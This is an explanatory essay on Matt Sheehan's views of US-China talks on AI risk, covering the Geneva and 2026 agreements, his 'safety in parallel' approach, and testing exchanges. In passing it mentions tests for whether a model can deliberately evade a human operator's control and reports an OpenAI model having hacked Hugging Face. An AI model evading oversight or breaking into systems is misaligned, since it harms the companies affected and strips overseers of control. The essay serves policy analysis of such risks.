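# Matt Sheehan on US-China Dialogue and Cooperation on AI Risk

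## Who is Matt Sheehan, and what official talks has he been judging?

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, who studies how China develops and governs artificial intelligence. According to his website, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as the first China correspondent of the World Post. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, and wrote *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), a book on the ties between China and California. He reads and speaks Mandarin and relies on it in his work. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast transcript from May 2026, he describes comparing two versions of a Chinese policy document a year apart and then asking people involved what the changes meant.

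Sheehan supports talks between the United States and China on the dangers of AI. He mainly wants the talks to improve what each country does at home, an approach he calls AI safety in parallel. He has much less hope for a treaty.

Such talks are either Track I, meaning official talks between governments, or Track II, meaning unofficial talks between experts from the two countries who do not negotiate for their governments. Scott Singer, who directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Sheehan, convenes Track II meetings on AI. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so Singer's opinions are his own and not Sheehan's. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argues that Track II is valuable but cannot replace direct contact between governments. The Track I record on AI is short: one meeting in Geneva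 in 2024, one sentence about nuclear weapons, a long gap, and then a burst of summit diplomacy in 2026.

### The agreement to talk, November 2023

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023, after some American effort, that their governments would hold talks on AI. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk that Beijing's first response to the proposal was "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials felt that it came as competition over AI was intensifying, and they were unhappy about export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Gewirtz does not claim to know whether the US persuaded them or wore them down. By his account, Beijing agreed when it saw that the world was looking to the two strongest AI powers for leadership, and that having AI on the agenda had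 little downside.

Gewirtz worked for the US, which was persuading China to talk, so his account is one party's memory of the negotiation. If he is right, China's agreement to talk gave Washington very little indication of what China wanted to discuss.

Sheehan commented on the summit the next day, in the AI section he wrote for *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). He called the result modest. The White House had at least written of a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese government had listed AI with matters such as counter-narcotics, on which the two sides should cooperate through existing or new channels. Neither government had explained what form the talks would take.

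His first piece of advice to Washington was to find out which part of the Chinese government it was dealing with. Chinese ministries were pushing different approaches to AI regulation, and the top leadership had sent mixed messages about which of them would lead abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had taken the lead on domestic AI rules and had led the drafting of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced at the Belt and Road Forum. Yet the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit. Sheehan wrote that the two bodies have different capabilities and concerns, and that American negotiators need to be clear about both for each counterpart. He did not say what each body would want from a dialogue. Presumably, a promise from the body that writes the rules can reach Chinese developers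 more directly than one from a body that does not. His second piece of advice, to put exchanges of knowledge ahead of binding agreements, became the core of his view of dialogue.

### Geneva, May 2024

When the talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Foreign Ministry led for China, rather than either of the bodies Sheehan had named. According to the ministry's summary, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese policy, the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The American co-chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council.

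Yang's delegation included officials from China's science ministry, industry ministry, Cyberspace Administration and state planning commission, and from the Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

The two governments met behind closed doors and published separate summaries. Keaten and Chan (2024) compare them in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. The Americans spoke about keeping AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Their spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese side protested against US "restrictions and pressure" on AI and asked for the United Nations to lead global governance, which Keaten and Chan note could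 sideline the United States. Both governments accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and repeated their commitment to what Biden and Xi had agreed in San Francisco. They signed nothing, and Geopolitechs judged that the meeting had no material outcome.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the Geneva talks achieved so little because the delegations were mismatched. In Singer's account, the United States brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted.

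The Chinese attendance list doesn't entirely fit Singer's account, because the delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator as well as diplomats. But the list doesn't show whether those agencies sent engineers or officials from their international departments, or who did the talking. The choice of chair supports Singer, since Yang's department handles relations with the United States and has no particular responsibility for AI. So does the protest over restrictions, which the ministry chose to publish. Singer is probably right about what each side wanted, but may have oversimplified who attended.

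Sullivan judges the meeting more favorably. He concedes that it produced no significant results, but he considers holding it an important step and writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He does not name those areas, and he had a stake in the meeting's reputation because he was national security adviser at the time.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons, November 2024

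The Biden years produced one agreed statement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed, in the words Sullivan quotes, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

It is a statement of shared belief by two leaders, well short of a formal agreement. It creates no legal duty and provides no way to check whether either country keeps to it. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves out the warning and intelligence systems that inform that decision, where AI could do harm even while a human still gives the order.

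Even so, it took more than a year to negotiate. American officials had hoped for something similar at the 2023 summit but went home without even an agreement to hold formal discussions. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis of that earlier failure, offers several possible reasons for Chinese caution. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI before. Washington had also already promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so it was offering Beijing nothing new. And a country can value a proposal less simply because a rival made it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. Other countries were hesitant too. During 2023, the United States removed a similar pledge from its own international declaration on military AI to avoid deterring other states from endorsing the rest.

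Sullivan also points to Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing to the sentence with Washington, China would visibly distance itself from Moscow, which is partly why he rejects the idea that the statement was easy. He says its value was in showing that two countries competing hard for leadership in AI could still manage a risk together. This seems fair, but the United States gave up nothing it had not already given up alone, and the sentence did not limit any company or commercial model. It is therefore weak evidence of how the two governments would handle a harder bargain.

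No comment by Sheehan specifically about Geneva or the nuclear statement has turned up, so his verdict on either is unknown.

### The lapse, and the return of the subject

Official talks on AI risk lapsed in 2025, and this time the United States was the reluctant side. After Donald Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. Gewirtz says this ruled out a dialogue with China, because the United States did not want one.

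He credits a single model with changing their minds. In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic began briefing officials on Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding security flaws in software alarmed them. They had previously dismissed this danger as speculation. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon.

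AI was on the agenda when Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. Gewirtz said both governments had been signalling this to the press. On the same podcast, Sheehan said he thought the push was coming from the American side, though he had no inside information. He expected few tangible results.

It is hard to establish how much the Beijing summit in May settled. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI-related risks among the results of that summit and a second one in Washington in September, without saying which one produced it. The concrete steps came in September.

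### The September 2026 agreements

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Chip export controls stayed out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The dispute over those controls had taken up much of the Geneva talks and was still unresolved. Looser controls were among Xi's main requests that same week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

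The Chinese commerce ministry announced four days later that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI. As reported in full in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), this was the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had held their first AI dialogue in Geneva. The subject had since moved from a channel led by diplomats and security officials to one led by trade negotiators.

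Trump meanwhile spoke as if none of this were happening. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg sees a split between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy, and events over the next two days support that reading.

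When Xi's visit ended, the two governments announced that they would set up an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and open a line of communication for AI-related incidents (the incident channel). The two-sentence Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) relayed the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "artificial intelligence".

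### Did the November round take place?

As of 5 December 2026, there are no known reports that the November round took place or that the governments cancelled it. They may have met quietly. The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should discuss next, still listed the round for November.

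There is more information about what each side wanted from the talks. Bessent said he expected them to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, as well as the incident alerts. The fullest Chinese description is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), by the media commentary account 玉渊谭天. It cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very tight in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposes a shared grading of AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control, and rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Its last proposal is a wider international setting for AI governance, which resembles the Chinese request in Geneva for a leading UN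 role.

None of this is an official Chinese agenda, but both lists include incident reporting, which is more common ground than the published summaries of the Geneva talks showed.

The incident channel was mostly an intention. Public statements did not specify who would staff it, which events would require a call, or what the government receiving the call should do. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

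It was also unclear who would speak for China. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the first meeting under the new dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, but it does not name the department. Sheehan had asked in 2023 which part of the Chinese state Washington would face. That question was still open, and a vice-premier's trade team had by then become another candidate.

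Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. Trump went further in a television interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports him saying that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails. On the same day, Trump said that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology, and three days earlier his government had tightened the limits on selling advanced AI chips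 to China. Ng reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

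## What does Sheehan think dialogue can achieve?

Two months before the September agreements, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, asked whether two superpowers competing over AI could also reduce its risks. He answered yes, provided they kept their goals modest. His argument for AI safety in parallel runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody, in Silicon Valley or Shanghai, yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful.
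2. It therefore matters less that the two countries agree to do the same things than that both get better at building AI safely.
3. The decisions with the most effect on safety happen inside each country, not between them.
4. Each government makes those decisions out of national and political self-interest, so it will act on a risk if it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other government does.
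5. Talks should therefore aim to improve each country's safety work and its knowledge of what the other is doing.

The second step follows easily from the first, since two governments can hardly bind each other to a safety method that nobody has invented. The fourth is more open to doubt. A self-interested government will guard against an accident that would hurt its own people, but it may care less about harm abroad, and it may skip precautions that it expects would make it lose the lead. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, and he accepts that his approach might not be enough and would then have to change quickly.

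Most of this was already in his November 2023 advice to put mutual awareness and exchanges of best practices ahead of binding agreements. He gave that advice in the commentary by Huang and colleagues because he thought domestic regulations were likely to matter more than any international agreement. He credited declarations such as the one from Britain's AI Safety Summit with symbolic value and with mobilizing money for research, but each country would apply the results through its own rules. He also thought the timing was good, since policymakers in both countries were still working out how to regulate AI and dialogue could influence them.

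One of Sheehan's examples of a "hard constraint" on AI developers was Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Domestic rules may matter more than treaties, but they don't necessarily last longer. The revocation also gives each country a reason to keep track of changes in the other's rules.

By 2026 Sheehan had named the approach and had somewhat lower hopes for anything beyond it. In *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, an April podcast episode from Differentiated Understanding, he said he would not even call it cooperation, or necessarily coordination. He ruled out the reasoning "I'll do the safety thing because you are". He was glad that other people were working on global governance structures that would bind both countries in advance, but he was not counting on them.

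### Better testing in both countries

Sheehan's first goal for dialogue is to make the AI systems built in both countries safer, because an AI catastrophe in one could spill over into the other. He thinks one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how they test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control.

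Sheehan said on ChinaTalk in May 2026 that testing for frontier risks at the leading Chinese labs was "nowhere near the level" of testing at the American ones. He argued that anyone who takes Chinese models seriously, including Americans, should want that testing to improve, even if American models stay ahead. He had in mind helping Chinese developers get better at running their own tests for China's security, not joint testing.

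He thinks the gap exists because Chinese labs already have so many government requirements to meet that they don't add voluntary tests for frontier risks. American labs have historically had few such requirements and have put a lot of effort into voluntary testing. A month earlier, on the Differentiated Understanding podcast, he gave a different reason, which was that developers behind the frontier worry less about its dangers because they expect others to encounter them first.

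Both explanations could be true. If the lag is the main cause, Chinese labs will probably test more as their models catch up, with or without a dialogue. If compliance is the main cause, the gap in testing could last until Chinese regulators require these tests or relax other requirements, and Americans would do better to talk to the regulators than to the labs.

It is hard to say how large the gap is, because Sheehan gave no figures and in April described what Chinese companies do as "quite opaque". He was still fairly confident that they did much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Singer points to Shanghai AI Lab as a counterexample. It has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's. This shows that at least one Chinese lab can do this work, but Sheehan counts it among the more safety-minded organizations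 in China, so it is probably weak evidence about the others.

Sheehan expects Americans to learn from the exchange too. Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and he thinks they could well make future breakthroughs in testing. China also already has more experience with regulation. Sheehan writes that over four years it has built the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules, which require models to be registered and tested, along with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. The early rules dealt with online information, while later ones cover companion chatbots and labels for AI-generated content. Safeguards for AI agents are emerging.

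Sheehan mostly admires the way Chinese regulators learn as they go. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he traces the labeling requirement back to a 2021 regulation that regulators hardly enforced. They then refined the requirement through further regulations and standards, settling the details in the fall of 2025. He doesn't want the United States to copy the Chinese system, much of which conflicts with American values on free speech and the state's power over companies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests a narrower lesson about incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, and American policymakers had discussed the idea but had no obvious best way to carry it out.

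Sheehan writes that China's regulation did not dramatically slow innovation. But he also says that complying with it is one reason Chinese labs do so little of the testing he cares about most, and he does not address the tension between these claims. An American regulator who copied the registration system without asking what the tests were for could end up with plenty of paperwork and less voluntary safety work.

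### When a test helps build the thing it tests for

The hardest problem for exchanges on testing is that they can spread the capabilities the tests are supposed to detect. A test is typically a set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers, so a developer can give a model the capability by training it on those tasks and rewarding high scores. RAND gives the example of an evaluation of how well a model can help with cyberattacks, which could also be used to train a model to help with them.

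Other safety research carries a similar risk. Interpretability research studies the inner workings of models, largely to help establish that they are safe. RAND notes that in a few cases interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips, such as Chinese developers under US export controls.

Sheehan acknowledges the problem and proposes favoring techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He writes that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

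If "25 percent safer" in the example means 25 percent fewer serious accidents, and the damage from each accident rises in proportion to capability, then expected harm falls by 23.5 percent (0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765). The 2 percent capability gain would have to make each accident about 33 percent worse before the technique did more harm than good. On these assumptions, sharing the technique is clearly right, with a wide margin for error.

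But before sharing the technique, someone would have to measure both effects on scales where percentages are meaningful. Singer describes tests in both countries as nascent and largely unstandardized, and notes that models change after release. Harm also might not rise in proportion to capability, since a 2 percent improvement matters a great deal if it allows a model to complete the last step in designing a pathogen.

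People may also use a safer system more boldly. RAND cites the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, but American policymakers hesitated to share it with Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. If the army in Sheehan's example responded to the safer model by using it 40 percent more, accidents would rise by 5 percent (0.75 × 1.40 = 1.05), leaving aside the capability gain.

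The calculation also leaves out competition between the US and China. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could still be valuable. Sheehan's figures are only an illustration of a sensible rule, which is to share a technique when the safety gain is by far the larger of the two. He says that monitoring the balance will be critical but doesn't say who should do it or how. In practice, experts would probably judge one technique at a time.

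If direct technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead. He said on ChinaTalk that people who work on testing disagree somewhat about the danger, but that talking to them had led him to believe there was a way to share relatively high-level information.

Singer would let the two countries discuss how to organize a red team, a group that looks for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. He thinks they should not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge from fields such as biology that could increase the risk. He would also have the US government work closely with AI developers so that officials don't give away secrets by accident.

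RAND is more cautious and considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. It suggests discussing topics such as risk management frameworks, incident reporting, the thresholds at which a capability should cause alarm, and how to run a government AI safety institute. These are roughly the topics Sheehan would treat as a fallback.

Singer's rule seems the easiest to apply, because officials can check a proposed exchange against a list of forbidden content without estimating percentages. Broad discussion is even safer, but it does less for Sheehan's first goal, because a Chinese lab that hears only that American companies use red teams learns very little about how to run one.

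### Confidence without trust

The second goal, mutual awareness, is meant to make the race less dangerous. Sheehan argues that leaders who have no information about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety in a reckless race to build the most powerful system. Dialogue lets each side explain rules that outsiders often badly misunderstand. For example, he says he regularly has to correct the belief that Xi personally decides China's AI rules. On the Differentiated Understanding podcast, he said the leadership sets broad limits, and scholars, officials and companies fill in the details.

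Sheehan thinks dialogue should build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology, its risks and how to reduce them. None of this requires trusting the other government to tell the truth and keep its promises, which he considers unrealistic and unnecessary. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans shouldn't simply believe them. But he argues that over the course of a dialogue, it often becomes clear whether they have put serious thought and effort into the problem.

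In April, he gave the example of someone who announces that the policy is to put humanity first and control the machines. If that person has nothing to add when asked for more, they probably haven't thought much about it. People who are working on the problem can describe their specific regulatory mechanisms and what each is supposed to accomplish. Preparing for a string of follow-up questions is much harder than memorizing a slogan.

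His own work offers modest support for this. Sheehan occasionally asks about a dozen Chinese specialists, who inform government regulation and company policy, to rank AI risks by how much they worry about them. Concern about jobs rose from sixth of seven in early 2024 to second in early 2026. He began hearing about this change in conversation in early 2025, some months before policy responses started to appear in official documents in the second half of that year. He calls the exercise very unscientific, with selection bias and no guarantee that participants reveal what they really believe. Jobs are also a less sensitive subject than the safeguards on a country's most powerful models.

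Even a frank conversation can show only what its participants understand, and they may not be the ones who decide what a lab does. People who understand a danger may also choose to run the risk. Sheehan acknowledges that understanding does not guarantee action, and he would also look closely at the other country's interests to estimate what it might do.

A more serious difficulty is that accurate information may not be reassuring. Sheehan thinks Chinese labs test for frontier risks much less than American labs do. An American official who learned this through dialogue would have one of their fears largely confirmed, and might conclude that the United States should race harder. Mutual awareness calms a race only if the truth is better than what each side imagined. The second goal therefore depends on the first, since better testing in China would make the truth more reassuring to American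 officials.

### Which exchanges belong to governments

Sheehan thinks both Track I and Track II dialogues can be used to share information about emerging threats and good safety practice, but he reserves Track II for less sensitive areas, which he does not list. They would presumably include explanations of regulation, while the details of a test for pathogen design would be left to governments.

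Sheehan does not appear to have publicly described any particular Track II meeting he attended. The closest he comes is his description of the ranking exercises, which he does not call Track II. American specialists have also taken part in these, and the two groups discuss their results afterwards. He said on the Differentiated Understanding podcast that he had seen "some real sort of traction" from exchanges of this general kind, but he gave no examples, so it is hard to judge how much effect they have had.

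Others have described in more detail what Track II can do. In *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), R. David Edelman discusses the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held for seven years. He says officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions, and unofficial experts can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown. Like Sheehan, he doesn't think such dialogue requires trust, and he bases it on mutual interest. Ryan Hass, another participant, says some meetings seem to achieve nothing but are followed by sudden progress.

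Not everyone would keep sensitive subjects for governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the recommendations of American and Chinese delegates, Sheehan not among them, who met in Beijing that October. The delegates wanted official talks on compatible testing methods, which they thought more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. But for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, they proposed a separate high-level dialogue among leading labs and safety experts, protected from pressures in the wider US-China relationship.

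That proposal has a practical advantage, because the people who know most about these tests work at the labs. The advantage of Sheehan's division is that governments can decide which secrets to protect. Singer's suggestion that officials work with developers would offer some of both advantages.

People involved in Track II may also be too hopeful about what governments can do. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former US officials with experience of talks with China and six people from Track II or AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll can't establish much, because it included only thirteen people, found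 through Kimmel's connections and referrals. Still, Sheehan's low expectations of official talks seem closer to those of the former officials.

### How a Brookings article used the idea

On 14 July 2026, nine days before Sheehan's own article appeared, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) endorsed the idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, crediting him with the right framework for the new official dialogue. They must have drawn on an earlier statement, and he had used the phrase publicly in April. They take "parallel" to mean that neither country should test its models, or hold back their development, only because the other agrees to do the same.

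MacCarthy and Schonander also make the plan more specific by proposing that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would share methods of testing models before release and of keeping them under control. This is fairly generous compared with RAND's technical agenda, and MacCarthy and Schonander don't discuss how to keep the sharing from improving Chinese models. They also hope the process will eventually restore a minimum of trust, which is not part of Sheehan's version.

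Their example of a parallel understanding is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. They think each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. The example fits the theory well, but even that announcement was slow to negotiate.

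## Where does Sheehan doubt that cooperation will work?

Sheehan expects little from any plan in which the two governments make each other a promise and then have to keep it.

### Binding agreements

In his July 2026 article, Sheehan wrote that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were "probably not possible right now". He doesn't argue the point at length, but it follows from his view of the two governments as self-interested rivals that don't trust each other and see AI as critical to their contest for supremacy. Such an agreement would also need a way to detect cheating, and Sheehan doesn't discuss how to do that for AI.

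Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives an example of an agreement that lacked enforcement. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not last. It depended on the intent behind a theft, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. An AI agreement could depend on something easier to observe, such as the number of chips in a data center. But a promise to hold a model back until it is safe would have much the same flaw as the 2015 promise, because someone would have to judge what counts as safe.

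### A grand bargain with a hotline

On ChinaTalk in May 2026, Sheehan described a "grand bargain" in which the US and China each hold back if the other does, and use a hotline to call each other as soon as something goes wrong. He said he had "very low expectations for that". He had just said that before Mythos, the Chinese government had put AI safety on its agenda but hadn't made up its mind about it. A government in that position is probably not ready to make such a bargain.

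Four months later, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. This counts somewhat against Sheehan, who had doubted the hotline along with the rest. But the governments agreed only to the easiest part of the bargain. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down, and that Trump said after the summit that he still intended to outpace China. The talks did make progress on the subject Sheehan wanted them to cover. In November, Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

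The agreement shows that both governments see some value in being able to warn each other, or at least in appearing to, but it isn't evidence that either would answer a call in a crisis. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line meant for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The governments presumably know that their existing lines need improvement, because they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

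Whether a government would use the channel probably depends on what it stands to lose by keeping quiet. A Lawfare article arguing for an AI hotline describes a scenario in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea. Washington would have good reason to call, since China might otherwise mistake the malfunction for an attack.

The reasons to warn the other country are weaker if thieves steal the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it. A warning would help the other country defend itself, but it would also reveal an embarrassing failure. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists such a theft among the events the channel should cover, though it may be the kind a government is most tempted to hide.

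Logogram finds that the existing lines lack speed, expertise, protocols and resilience, and wants American officials to be able to reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The technical talks that Sheehan prefers could help with both, because the people answering the phone would already know each other and have discussed what an incident looks like.

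### Chips for safety

In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise to do more on AI safety. Sheehan thinks American negotiators should refuse such a deal. If it is all that Chinese officials are interested in, he writes, "we should walk away".

Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe is a complex, changing problem, so progress takes a "genuine and sustained desire" to solve it. He argues that a government that does the work as a half-hearted concession to another country will not succeed.

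Sheehan doesn't explain how the failure would happen, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose a Chinese lab agreed to run a fixed list of tests in return for chips. It would have a reason to run and pass those tests, but no new reason to look for dangers missing from the list or to replace a test that had stopped being informative. American officials could count the tests but could hardly measure the effort behind them. The lab would use the chips to train stronger models, for which the old tests would be less and less adequate. Beijing might even hold back safety work that it would otherwise have done for its own sake, because it could now trade that work for chips.

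The argument is less convincing when outsiders can easily check the promise. If China offered to publish its labs' test results in return for slightly looser controls, the results could be useful even if the labs published them reluctantly. Sheehan would reject that trade too, but his stated reason doesn't fully justify rejecting it. He would also need to show that the chips would do more harm than the results would do good, which may well be true.

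His colleague Singer also wants Washington to reject trading chips for safety, as he says it did in 2024. Singer says a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". Sheehan has said he doesn't expect such a bargain, but he doesn't appear to have called it undesirable.

Washington shows little sign of wanting to loosen its export controls, since it tightened them again just before the Shenzhen summit. Analysts expect the new limits to strain the truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede in return for looser controls. Gewirtz said on ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators were stopping labs from buying Nvidia's chips because they worried about the leverage this would give the United States. Yet Xi asked for looser controls in September.

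### A safety test and a long delay

Sheehan's parallel approach suits some safety measures much better than others, as a hypothetical example shows. Countries A and B are about to release equally powerful models. The numbers are invented and measure how much country A gains or loses. Country B faces the same choices, with the same gains and losses.

Country A can first run a safety test that costs 1 and prevents an expected 5 in damage from accidents at home. A gains 4 from the test whatever country B does, so the two countries have nothing to negotiate, although A's engineers might learn from B's how to run a better test.

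Country A can also delay its model for six months to make it safer. If B releases on time, A loses its place in the race, worth 10, and prevents only 4 in damage because B's model is still in use, for a result of −6. If both countries delay, neither falls behind, so A's loss drops to 3 and the damage prevented rises to 8, for a result of +5. If only B delays, A gains a temporary lead worth 3.

| | A delays | A releases on time |
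|---|---|---|
| B delays | +5 | +3 |
| B releases on time | −6 | 0 |

If A expects B to release on time, A should do the same. With these numbers, A does better by delaying only if it thinks the chance that B will delay too is above 75 percent. Mutual awareness could help even without a treaty, provided it gave A good evidence that B was holding its model back.

If the temporary lead is worth 7 instead of 3, each country does better by releasing on time, whatever the other does. Both release and end up with 0, although each would have had +5 if both had delayed. Better information can't solve this problem. The countries would need an agreement that heavily penalized cheating, which Sheehan thinks is probably impossible for now.

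Which version is more accurate depends on how much the two governments value a lead of several months. If Sheehan is right that both see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, they probably value it highly.

### Proposals that go further

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to take up pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing as soon as possible, but the letter did not specify one.

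The think tank did not expect a treaty either. It proposed that the American side begin with a technical briefing on how an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and let the Chinese side ask questions. It then listed five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require the two countries to slow development
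- a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace its own developers
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control and aligned with human intentions
- a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing

Later that month, the governments agreed to something like the red phone and to another round of talks, but they announced nothing on pacing. On 8 September, Bessent had already dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Country A reasons the same way when it expects B to release on time.

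Like Sheehan, the Center for American Progress thinks that serious talks require self-interest, not trust. It argues that the Communist Party has reason to fear a rogue AI as a threat to its rule, and probably thinks one would most likely come from an American lab rushing out a new model. This gives Beijing a good reason to want American labs to slow down, but less reason to slow down its own.

The proposal on publishing research is much closer to Sheehan's approach. The think tank argues that the United States might want to publish some of this work even if China published nothing, because doing so could make Chinese models safer.

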